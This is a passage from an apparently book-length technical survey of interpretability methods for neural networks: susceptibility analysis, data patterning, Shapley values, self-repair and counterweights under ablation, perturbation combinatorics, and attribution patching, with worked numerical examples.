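Subtracting each column's average, which is −1, leaves −2 and +2 in the first row and +2 and −2 in the second. The one remaining direction of variation has opposite signs for A and B, and also for the two patterns, so it pairs A with repeated phrases and B with closing brackets. With thousands of rows and dozens of columns, principal component analysis (PCA) does the same by finding the directions along which the rows vary most. Baker and colleagues call the whole procedure structural inference.

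The researchers interpret a negative value as "expression", meaning that the component helps to predict the pattern, and a positive value as "suppression", meaning that it works against the pattern. For example, suppose component A helps to predict repeated phrases. If we add repeated phrases to the data, damaging A increases the loss more, so weights that damage A become less probable and the average damage falls.

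The second reading is unreliable. In this example, A has no effect on closing brackets, yet its susceptibility to them is +1, because D compares the loss on brackets with the loss on all text, and damaging A raises the loss on the text as a whole. Baker and colleagues justify their reading using the covariance of m with the pattern's own loss, which is zero here. But they subtract each component's average from the values they analyse, so a positive value can merely mean that the component helps with this pattern less than with most.

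### Sampling the weights

Nobody can average over all the weights near w*, so Baker and colleagues sample them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Starting from w*, it repeats the update

w ← w − (ε/2)·[ nβ·∇L(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + √ε·(random noise)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of text and ε is the step size. The gradient pulls the weights towards a low loss, the γ term pulls them back to w*, and the noise keeps them moving. At intervals, the experimenter records the losses needed for the covariance. For whole datasets, Baker and colleagues used γ = 300, nβ = 30, ε = 0.001, batches of 64 and four independent runs of 200 draws each. For single tokens they used batches of 16 and 100 draws.

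They need a separate set of runs for each component, in which only that component's weights move, to get ⟨mD⟩ and ⟨m⟩. The average ⟨D⟩ comes from runs in which all the weights move. It is the same for every component, so it adds a shared pattern to all of their responses. This may partly explain why the strongest direction in the results is one that all the components share.

Successive draws from the sampler resemble each other, so 200 draws carry less information than 200 independent ones. If ε is too large, the sampling becomes unstable. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation, and write that the effect of the sampler's settings on the estimates is still poorly understood. The sampler can also move the weights well beyond the local neighbourhood. It then becomes a form of weight noise, and χ is no longer the derivative in the definition. *Bridging Singular Learning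 Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) found that its SGLD runs moved the weights this far, and therefore treats the results as responses to a larger perturbation.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Susceptibilities are averages over a probability distribution, while a real network comes out of a particular training run. The framework does not address whether continued training would reproduce the response. Checking this requires training a network on the shifted data.

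### Finding a known circuit

Baker and colleagues tested structural inference on a 3-million-parameter language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Earlier studies had identified its induction circuit, five heads that together continue a repeated sequence. If "the cat" has appeared before, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". The researchers took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, estimated every head's susceptibility to every token, and applied PCA to the estimates for each layer.

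The strongest direction accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. All heads shared it, and it mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The next direction accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but the five heads of the induction circuit had one sign along it and the other eleven heads had the opposite sign. In the data, it separated repeated sequences from word endings. Random signs would divide the eight heads of one layer correctly less than 1% of the time. The result held in four models trained with different seeds.

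This locates a circuit using only the network's responses. But Baker and colleagues already knew which heads they hoped to find, and on an unfamiliar network they might well have ignored a direction that explained 0.4% of the variance. They also compared susceptibilities with the effects of ablation, token by token, for two heads on two kinds of text, and found a negligible correlation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, which may be true, but it also means that a head's susceptibility to a token doesn't predict how removing the head will affect that token.

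A new discovery would be better evidence. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped the same model's tokens, placing those with similar responses close together. Spaces and line breaks stuck out from the rest in a "fin", ordered by how many spaces came before them. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model has some structure for counting spaces.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this by changing the training text. When they collapsed long runs of spaces into single spaces and trained a new model, the fin lost its order. They then predicted that long runs of closing curly brackets would produce a similar fin for brackets, and the prediction was correct. Successfully predicting the effect of an untested perturbation is the second grade of understanding. But this prediction concerns the shape of a map and doesn't identify the mechanism that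 does the counting.

### The clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved on to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They sampled 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text and estimated the response of 32 components to each token, giving each token a list of 32 numbers. They then linked each token to the 45 others with the most similar lists and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

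The search found 510 clusters, many of which reflect how a token is used rather than which token it is. An asterisk used for multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In most of the 30 random clusters they checked, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

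They compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. A cluster matched a feature if the feature was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens, and 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. The autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M, and they had nearly 100,000 features in total. Most of the matched features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so the matches are fairly specific. A match shows that the two methods group the same tokens together, but not that either has found the computation behind them.

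Gordon and colleagues also repeated the analysis with Gaussian noise on the weights, setting nβ to zero so that the loss did not influence the sampling. This produced 288 clusters, more than half as many as with the loss. The loss does add information, because without it the clusters were smaller and less varied, and the analysis did not separate opening from closing quotation marks.

Larger models gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358 for models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the sampling or the clustering is probably getting worse. Tokens from the original 510 clusters still grouped together when Gordon and colleagues regrouped them using the larger models' responses, whereas random sets of tokens did not. However, all of these models learned from the same collection of text, so the agreement could come from patterns in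 the text that any competent model would respond to. A list of such patterns is useful, but it doesn't show which components handle each one or how.

### Choosing data to change the network

The response matrix can also be used in reverse. Suppose we want to change the average damage for A by −8 and leave B as it is, in the example above. If we add an amount a of repeated phrases and b of closing brackets, the responses must satisfy

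−3a + b = −8 and a − 3b = 0

The solution is a = 3 and b = 1. Adding only repeated phrases would have changed B as well. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. A real matrix has far more tokens than components, so many different changes to the data would give the intended response, and they choose the smallest using the matrix's pseudo-inverse:

change in data = χ⁺ × (intended change in the components)

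They first applied this to the induction circuit. They found the tokens most strongly associated with it in the response matrix, then trained four new models at each of four weightings, with those tokens counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. The circuit hardly formed at zero and formed earlier than usual at two and four. Models trained with the usual weighting typically had one induction head, while those trained with the fourfold weighting often had three.

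Unsurprisingly, a model that never learns from repeated phrases fails to learn to repeat them. The result is more interesting because the researchers chose the tokens by measuring the model rather than by looking for repetition. The change was not very precise, since responses to numbers and parts of words also shifted, and all the reweighted models had a higher loss on the original text. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

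A harder test used small transformers that judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Testing the model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a counting model accepts them.

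Wang and Murfet wanted to control which rule a new model would learn. For a whole network, nβ·⟨m⟩ estimates the local learning coefficient, which is low if the weights can vary a lot without raising the loss. If two solutions have equal loss, theory predicts that Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet assumed that ordinary training behaves similarly, and looked for training examples that would raise the coefficient for one rule more than for the other. They then made two new datasets with extra examples of these kinds and trained 100 models on each.

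| Training data | Intended rule | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More sequences that are well nested except for two extra closing brackets | Counting | 0.004 |
| More sequences whose counts differ by two | Nesting | 0.497 |

Both datasets moved the models in the intended direction. Because this happened in real training runs, it partly answers the objection that susceptibilities describe only a theoretical distribution. With the dataset meant to favour counting, the coefficient rose for nesting models and hardly changed for counting models, and all 100 new models learned to count. The researchers had correctly predicted both how the data would affect the coefficients and which rule would result. This meets the fourth grade of understanding, building to specification, but only for a very small model and a choice between two rules.

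The dataset meant to favour nesting worked, but not for the intended reason. It was supposed to raise the coefficient for counting models, but it lowered the coefficient for all models, most of all for nesting ones. This is closer to the repair by Lazebnik's biologists, who get the radio working without knowing why. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a theory of infinitesimal shifts, which is plausible because they replaced about a third of the original examples, compared with 18% in the dataset that behaved as predicted.

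*Patterning in Practice* (2026) extends the approach to removing biases from reward models by changing the preference data they learn from. Uses like this will usually require large changes to the data, and a first-order estimate may be wrong for large changes. The estimate also assumes that the response to two shifts together is the sum of the responses to each, which is false when components interact.

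## Redundant and compensating parts

Suppose an output is the larger of two numbers, y = max(a, b), and both a and b are 1. If we set either one to 0, y is still 1, because the other is 1. If we set both to 0, y falls to 0. An experimenter who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither part matters, although y depends only on a and b.

The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Here the joint effect is −1 and the separate effects sum to 0, so the interaction is −1.

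Shapley values, which average a part's effect over every order of adding the parts, give both parts credit. Whichever part we add first raises y from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. But a value of ½ doesn't show that the parts are redundant. Each part would also get ½ if y were min(a, b), which needs both parts, or the average of a and b.

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, illustrate redundancy with an orchestra. If one string player is missing, the others can usually cover, so each player has a fairly small Shapley value. Their values can still add up to a large total, because the performance would suffer badly without any strings.

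If two parts oppose each other, removing one can make it seem more important than it is. Suppose part B pushes a game-playing network towards standing still, and part A cancels that push. The output is 1 if the network keeps playing and 0 if it stands still.

| Parts removed | y = max(a, b) | A brakes B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |
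| Shapley value of B | ½ | −½ |

Part A does nothing except cancel the harm from part B, so the network plays just as well with both parts removed. Removing only A stops play altogether, which makes A look indispensable.

### A neuron that matters less than one of its links

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a pair like this in a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They produced the network with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies the wiring and weights and keeps the highest-scoring versions. The network receives 12 numbers that summarise two frames of the game and chooses among six actions. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. When they fed it noise instead of the game, it scored 175, so it had learned something, but not much.

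They silenced every neuron and cut every link, one at a time, with 512 samples for each. They then removed parts in combination, using 1,000 random orderings to estimate each part's Shapley value.

The results for the neuron they number 0 look contradictory:

- Removing neuron 0, along with all 11 of its links, had almost no effect on the score.
- Cutting only the link from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other link or removing any neuron.
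- The combined analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron of all.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and a link from neuron 0 to itself inhibits it. If we cut the self-link, the activity of neuron 0 grows until "no action" beats the other five actions, and the player stands still and gets shot. Removing the whole neuron removes the self-link too, but also removes the activity that the link was inhibiting. Cutting the link from −4 to 0 is harmless, and cutting it together with the self-link restores the score. Neurologists have similarly seen a second brain lesion reverse the deficit caused by the first, in both cats and people.

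Neuron 0 can rank highest even though removing it is harmless, because a Shapley value averages over many incomplete networks. Neuron 0 contributes almost nothing when every other neuron is present, so its high value must come from groups in which others are missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the value to the self-link, but that can't be the full explanation. Removing the neuron always removes both the self-link and the input from −4, so the freezing they describe never occurs. It is still unclear why damaged versions of the network do better with neuron 0.

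The lesions that lowered the score most also changed the correlations between the neurons' activities most, so this second measurement made the single-lesion ranking look better supported than it was. The Shapley values had no such relationship with the changes in correlation. The link from −4 to 0 did stand out, with a large negative Shapley value in the combined analysis, although cutting it alone did nothing. But the researchers had to record the neurons' activity during play to find out that the self-link acted as a brake.

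### Self-repair in language models

Removing a part of the Space Invaders network or a language model leaves the remaining weights fixed, but it can change the activations of later components because their inputs change. Researchers call it self-repair when these changes offset part of the removal's effect. An early example came from GPT-2 small's circuit for the two-name indirect object identification (IOI) task. Attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When experimenters ablated them, other heads, called backup name movers, copied it instead.

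To measure self-repair, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two effects. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, without counting anything it does through later components. Ablating the head and letting the later layers respond gives its total effect. Then

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

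If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's outputs on other prompts and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. The later layers compensated most when a middle layer was replaced, restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

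Part of the restoration came from later attention layers, which contributed more after the ablation. In the examples shown, the contribution of an attention layer about two layers later increased, while most of the others hardly changed. The Hydra effect is named for this response, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The rest of the restoration came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's favoured token but lowered it less after the ablation. At layer 23, the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response, but almost all of that response came from the MLPs. The name therefore suits the earlier layers better than layer 23, where the effect is most predictable.

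Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Some researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout. They suggest that ordinary training may occasionally break components and so have a similar effect, but they call this conjecture.

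Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They found self-repair in many later heads of models from several families, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. For some tokens, the repair was larger than the head's original direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

They give two mechanisms. One is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. Suppose the logit of the right token is 15, of which a head contributes 0.5. Without the head, the other contributions add up to 14.5. If removing the head also shrinks the residual stream, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number. If that makes the remaining contributions 1.02 times larger, the logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. It has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no later component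 has responded to the removal.

On average, this rescaling compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. The result also depends on the type of ablation. They looked at the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The rescaling enlarged the other contributions on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's activations with activations from other text, and on all of them when they used zeros.

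The other mechanism is in the late MLPs. Suppose one component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. If we ablate the first component, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in the last MLP, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Which neurons do this changes with the prompt, so researchers can't remove self-repair by switching off a fixed set of neurons.

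Neither mechanism requires a spare part that starts working when another fails. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but came to suspect that many cases are by-products of pushing the model off-distribution. They also report evidence for real backups. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. So they can evidently do this themselves, and in an intact model they seem to receive a signal from earlier in the model that it has already been done.

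### Patching and ablation without any repair

Activation patching and ablation can give different estimates of a component's importance. Self-repair is an obvious possible explanation, but Khemais (2026) shows in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that the estimates can differ even when nothing in the network responds to the ablation.

Consider a network that answers A if its score is positive and B if it is negative. Two components add to the score. On an input whose answer is B, each contributes −½, for a total of −1. On a matching input whose answer is A, each contributes 1, for a total of 2. We run the network on the B input and change one component:

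- **Patching** replaces its −½ with the 1 from the A input. The score becomes 1 − ½ = ½, and the answer flips.
- **Ablation** replaces its −½ with 0. The score becomes 0 − ½ = −½, and the answer stays the same.

Patching alone would suggest that either component is sufficient to decide the answer, but ablation alone would suggest that either is dispensable. The results differ because patching changes the score by the difference between a component's contributions on the two inputs, here 1½, while ablation changes it by the size of the contribution on the current input, here ½. Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other.

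The disagreement he attributes to redundancy also arises from the same numbers with only one component. If that component contributes −½ on the B input and 1 on the A input, and the score is its contribution minus ½, then the score is −1 on the B input and ½ on the A input. Patching raises the score from −1 to ½, as before, but ablation raises it only to −½. The results differ because zero is only a third of the way from −½ to 1, so ablation changes the score in the same direction but by less.

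Changing weights rather than activations doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Khemais proves that removing a direction from one component's activation has the same effect as removing it from that component's output weights. In five trained networks, the results of the two methods differed by less than a hundred-thousandth of a logit.

The theorem assumes that contributions are additive. His experiments use small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. In the main task, the input consists of key-value pairs followed by a marker and one more symbol. The marker indicates whether the symbol is a key to look up or a coded key that the network has to decode first. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP flipped 85% of answers, but ablating the weights that produce this output left 57% of answers correct.

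In another network, removing a single attention head made the network decode on 93% of inputs with uncoded keys, when it should not have. Removing both that head and the MLP in its layer caused the opposite error. The network failed to decode 97.7% of the coded keys but handled the uncoded ones almost perfectly. Someone who assumed that a larger ablation does more of the same damage would not have predicted this.

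This work explains how patching and ablation can disagree, but it doesn't account for the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues measured the contributions of later layers and found that they changed, whereas the additive model assumes they stay fixed.

### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, accept that later components change after an ablation. They argue that these components were already counteracting the ablated one in the intact model and now have less to counteract, rather than that ablation switches them on.

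The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict.

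They didn't just delete the core's signal. They set it to a series of values, or doses, written λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value for the statement, at λ = −1 it has its value for the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much a later unit, such as a neuron, contributed to the correct verdict. If a backup switches on only when the core fails, its contribution should stay level and then jump. They found something close to a straight line:

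contribution = baseline + γλ

A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. For one Gemma neuron, the contribution on true statements is about −0.33 − 0.73λ. In the intact model (λ = 1) it is −1.06, so the neuron works against the correct verdict. At λ = 0 it is −0.33. An experimenter who ablated the core to that point would see an improvement of 0.73 and might call it repair. At λ = −1 the contribution is +0.40. The neuron now supports the correct verdict, but only because it still opposes the core, which now supports the wrong one.

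Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved with the core. The proportion may not hold elsewhere, since Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also found that a unit's slope tends to be steeper when its input weights align with the core's output, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This alignment roughly predicts, before any ablation, how strongly a unit will respond, but not whether it will help or hinder.

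Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well, but a slightly curved fit through the same three doses had about a sixth of the squared error. The response is therefore smooth and roughly straight within the normal range of the core, and levels off beyond it.

A smooth response rules out a sudden switch, but I don't think it rules out a backup in the sense that matters for interpreting an ablation.

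A backup could also take over gradually. A unit with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −1 contributes nothing in the intact model, ½ when the core is at half strength (λ = ½) and 1 when λ is 0. Its line slopes downwards like a counterweight's, but it replaces the lost signal. The two can be distinguished by their contribution in the intact model, where some of the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested opposed the verdict and others were inert.

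They also applied the method to the IOI circuit. Seven of the ten later heads that the name movers could influence followed the line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress copied names. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Most of the apparent repair in this circuit could therefore come from one head suppressing the name less, and a smaller part from real backup.

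One head seemed to break the rule because its response was curved. When the researchers held the suppressing head at its partner value along with the core, the response became straight and almost four times as steep, so the suppressing head had been masking most of it.

They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to LayerNorm, which disagrees with Rushing and Nanda's results. The figures aren't really comparable, because removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, whereas swapping in the value from a partner statement needn't.

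The dose may also explain some of the variation Rushing and Nanda saw between tokens, because replacing an activation with its average gives a different dose on every prompt. This replacement put 40% of prompt pairs outside the normal range for one of the two name movers in the core, and 8% for the other.

### Telling a backup from arithmetic

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Rescaling, a counterweight or a backup could each explain the difference of 1.4. The numbers in the table are invented, and each column assumes that only one of the three explanations applies.

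| Experiment | Rescaling | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Remove the head, with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value | −2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Contribution of the later component, before and after removing the head | No such component | −1.4, then 0 | 0, then 1.4 |
| Remove only the later component | No such component | +1.4 | 0 |
| Remove both | No such component | −0.6 | −2 |

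Holding the normalization divisor fixed shows whether rescaling explains the compensation. Removing the later component from the intact model then raises the logit if that component is a counterweight and leaves it unchanged if it is an idle backup. Removing both the earlier and later components confirms the result. In a real model, all three effects can occur together, and the later component may be a group of neurons that changes with the prompt, so the differences will be less clear.

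The original −0.6 means different things in the two cases. A counterweight cancels 1.4 of the head's 2 in the intact model, so −0.6 is a fair measure of the head's net effect there. If the other part is a backup, the head supplies the full 2 in the intact model, and the ablation understates its contribution.

Backup components seem to make ablation results harder to interpret in practice. Khemais cites a 2026 study in which Gong and colleagues examined nine models and found that ablations activated dormant backups and distorted the importance scores of other components.

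### What a null result shows

If ablating one component changes nothing, the rest of the network can produce the same result without it, for the inputs, replacement value and measure used in that experiment. This is useful for someone who wants to remove that one component to save memory.

A component whose removal has no effect may still be active, and may even be a cause of the output. In the max example, removing a has no effect, but raising it to 2 raises y to 2, which is enough to make it a cause on Woodward's account. Such a component may also be unsafe to remove along with others that gave null results. In the same example, removing either part alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both destroys it.

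A sensible next step is to measure the component's direct effect. If it is large, something is offsetting the ablation, and the experiments in the table can help identify it. A small direct effect is less informative, especially in early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects even though their direct effects were almost zero, because these layers act through later ones. When the direct effect is small, patching in an activation from a contrasting input can show whether the component is able to change the answer. An ablation may miss this if its replacement value is too close to the original.

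Self-repair matters less to a researcher who only wants to know which components belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important one will often stand out even if self-repair hides most of its effect. Researchers are most likely to miss components near the cut-off for inclusion and components with a backup that replaces them completely. To find a complete backup, a researcher has to remove it together with the component it replaces, and one who doesn't know where it is may have to try a very large number of pairs.

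## The number of possible perturbations

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, so a researcher can remove every head in turn with 144 experiments. To find a head and another that fully compensates for its loss, the researcher has to remove heads in pairs, and there are 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. There are 487,344 groups of three, and 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, groups of any size.

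The table shows how long the experiments would take one after another, on a single prompt, if each took 10 milliseconds.

| Components | Number | One at a time | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small | 24 | 0.2 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Attention heads of GPT-2 small | 144 | 1.4 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| MLP neurons of GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 6 minutes | 79 days |
| Weights of a 7-billion-weight model | 7 billion | 2.2 years | 8 billion years |

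A thousand machines could change each weight of the larger model individually in 19 hours, but changing each pair would still take 8 million years. Trying every combination of even the 144 heads would take 7 × 10³³ years. All of these times are for one prompt, and an effect measured on one prompt may not hold on another.

The number of possible perturbations depends on what we call a component. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks don't naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can keep the number small by choosing large components, but they learn little about how a network works from finding that a whole layer matters.

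The table also allows only one change to each component. Trying five values for each of 10 weights gives 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) combinations, which take 27 hours to test. With 20 weights, testing every combination takes 30,000 years.

### The ball inside the cube

Most people who test a model avoid these numbers by changing one thing at a time. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) calls this the most popular practice in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs and settings. It uses geometry to show how little of the space of possible inputs and settings this practice covers.

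Suppose a model has k settings, each of which can vary from −1 to 1, with 0 as its normal value. The possible combinations fill a cube with k dimensions. If we change only one setting, we never get further than a distance of 1 from the centre, so every test falls inside a ball of radius 1 that just touches the cube's faces. The corners, where every setting is at an extreme, are at a distance of √k. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

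π^(k/2) / ( 2ᵏ · Γ(k/2 + 1) )

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, so that Γ(k/2 + 1) is (k/2)! when k is even.

| Settings | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.524 |
| 10 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

With ten settings, 99.75% of the combinations lie outside the ball. Saltelli calls this "a state of total blindness" about what the model does when all its settings can move freely. Even the ball overstates the region tested, because the tests lie only on the lines through its centre. The smallest convex shape that contains them all is a diamond, which holds 1/k! of the combinations for k settings, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ for ten.

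But an untested combination may still be predictable. If the output is a weighted sum of 20 settings, 21 runs are enough to calculate it at every point of the cube, including the corners. The volume outside the ball matters only as far as the settings interact. Networks contain strong interactions, such as those between a head and its backup, so the warning applies to them. However, the 99.75% figure doesn't measure how wrong the predictions will be.

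If the output depends on only two of the 20 settings, the ball covers 78.5% of the combinations of those two. Mathematicians say such an output has low effective dimension. The dimensions can also be combinations of settings. An output that depends only on the sum of 7 billion weights has one effective dimension, although every weight affects it. Low effective dimension greatly reduces the number of experiments needed if someone can find the directions that matter, but those directions can change with the input.

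### Random trials

Saltelli's remedy is to spread the tests as evenly as possible over the whole space. Choosing them at random is a simple way to do this, and it works very well for estimating averages.

Suppose we remove a random set of heads, score the damage from 0 to 1, and repeat this n times with a new set each time. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of the n scores differs from the true average by ε or more:

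probability ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

To be within 0.05 with 95% confidence, we need 2·exp(−2n × 0.05²) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 738. The formula doesn't contain the number of heads, so 738 trials are enough for a network with 144 heads or 144 million. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials.

However, an average damage of 0.1 could mean that perturbing any set of heads does slight damage, or that perturbing one set in ten destroys the behaviour and perturbing the rest does nothing. The average also doesn't show which heads are responsible.

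The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to find. If a fraction p of all perturbations causes a failure, the probability of seeing no failures in n random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. We need about 3,000 trials to be 95% confident of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure, and 3 million for a one-in-a-million failure. 738 trials without a failure show only that probably fewer than about 0.4% of perturbations cause one.

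Even a very low failure rate does not protect against someone who searches for failures, as Bushnaq and colleagues showed with a worst-case search on their decomposed language model.

### Finding one pair among 10,296

Random trials can also find a particular combination, but the number needed depends on their design. Suppose a behaviour fails only if heads A and B are both removed, and no other head affects it. If we remove a random pair in each trial, we need about 31,000 trials for a 95% chance of removing A and B together, three times as many as trying every pair once would take.

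Removing each head with probability ½ is much better. A quarter of the trials then remove both A and B. Whenever the behaviour survives, we can rule out every pair of removed heads, usually more than two thousand pairs. After 70 trials, the chance that only the right pair remains is about 97%.

A real language model with half its heads missing will almost never complete a sentence correctly, and if every trial ends in failure, none of them rules anything out. Removing a tenth of the heads at a time does less damage and takes about 1,300 trials, still far fewer than 10,296. The saving depends on the assumption that very few combinations matter. If hundreds of pairs could each cause the failure, most trials would remove at least one of them.

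### Attribution patching

Another shortcut is to estimate the results of the experiments instead of running them. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron's activation separately at every token. Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion such activations when it reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching in each one separately from another prompt would take 2.7 billion runs of the model.

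Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let a be an activation on the original prompt, a′ the same activation on the other prompt, and m the measure of behaviour. Then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The two forward passes give a′ and a for every component, and the backward pass gives every slope ∂m/∂a at once. The formula assumes that m changes linearly between a and a′. Researchers can then patch, say, the 1,000 components with the largest estimates to measure their true effects. This takes about a thousand runs instead of billions and reveals which of those components the estimate ranked too high. The main weakness is that researchers never test the components it ranked too low, so those errors go unnoticed.

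Kramár and colleagues identify two common reasons for missing a component, one of which is saturation. An attention head converts scores into weights between 0 and 1 that determine how much it reads from each token. If only one token's score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. If patching lowers the score from 8 to −2, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 8 is only 0.000335, so a straight line with that slope gives a change of −0.0034, about 260 times too small. To fix this, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

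The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the measure by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later components, for a total effect of 0.05. If the indirect effect is estimated as −0.9975, which is 5% too large, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true effect. Counterweights make this kind of error likely because they cancel most of an earlier component's effect.

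To find such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the estimates. When they block the layer responsible for the −0.95, the estimate rises to 1.00. In a 12-layer model, their average would be about 0.09, which is nearly twice the true effect but large enough to put the component on the list for testing.

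Kramár and colleagues compared the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and the corrections, which together make up AtP\*, improved it further. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text instead of a matched pair such as Barcelona–Spain and Beijing–China. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so the extra backward passes are less useful when averaging over many prompts, and in that case they recommend the uncorrected method for neurons.

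These tests measured how well the methods rank components. Kramár and colleagues present no evidence about how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones. The ranking can also depend on which approximation is used. Li and Subramani's two gradient-based methods produced such different circuits for the same task that at least one must often have included the wrong components.

Even perfect attribution patching would only reproduce the results of patching components one at a time. If a head has a complete backup and patching it changes nothing, the correct estimate of its effect is zero.

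### Testing components in groups

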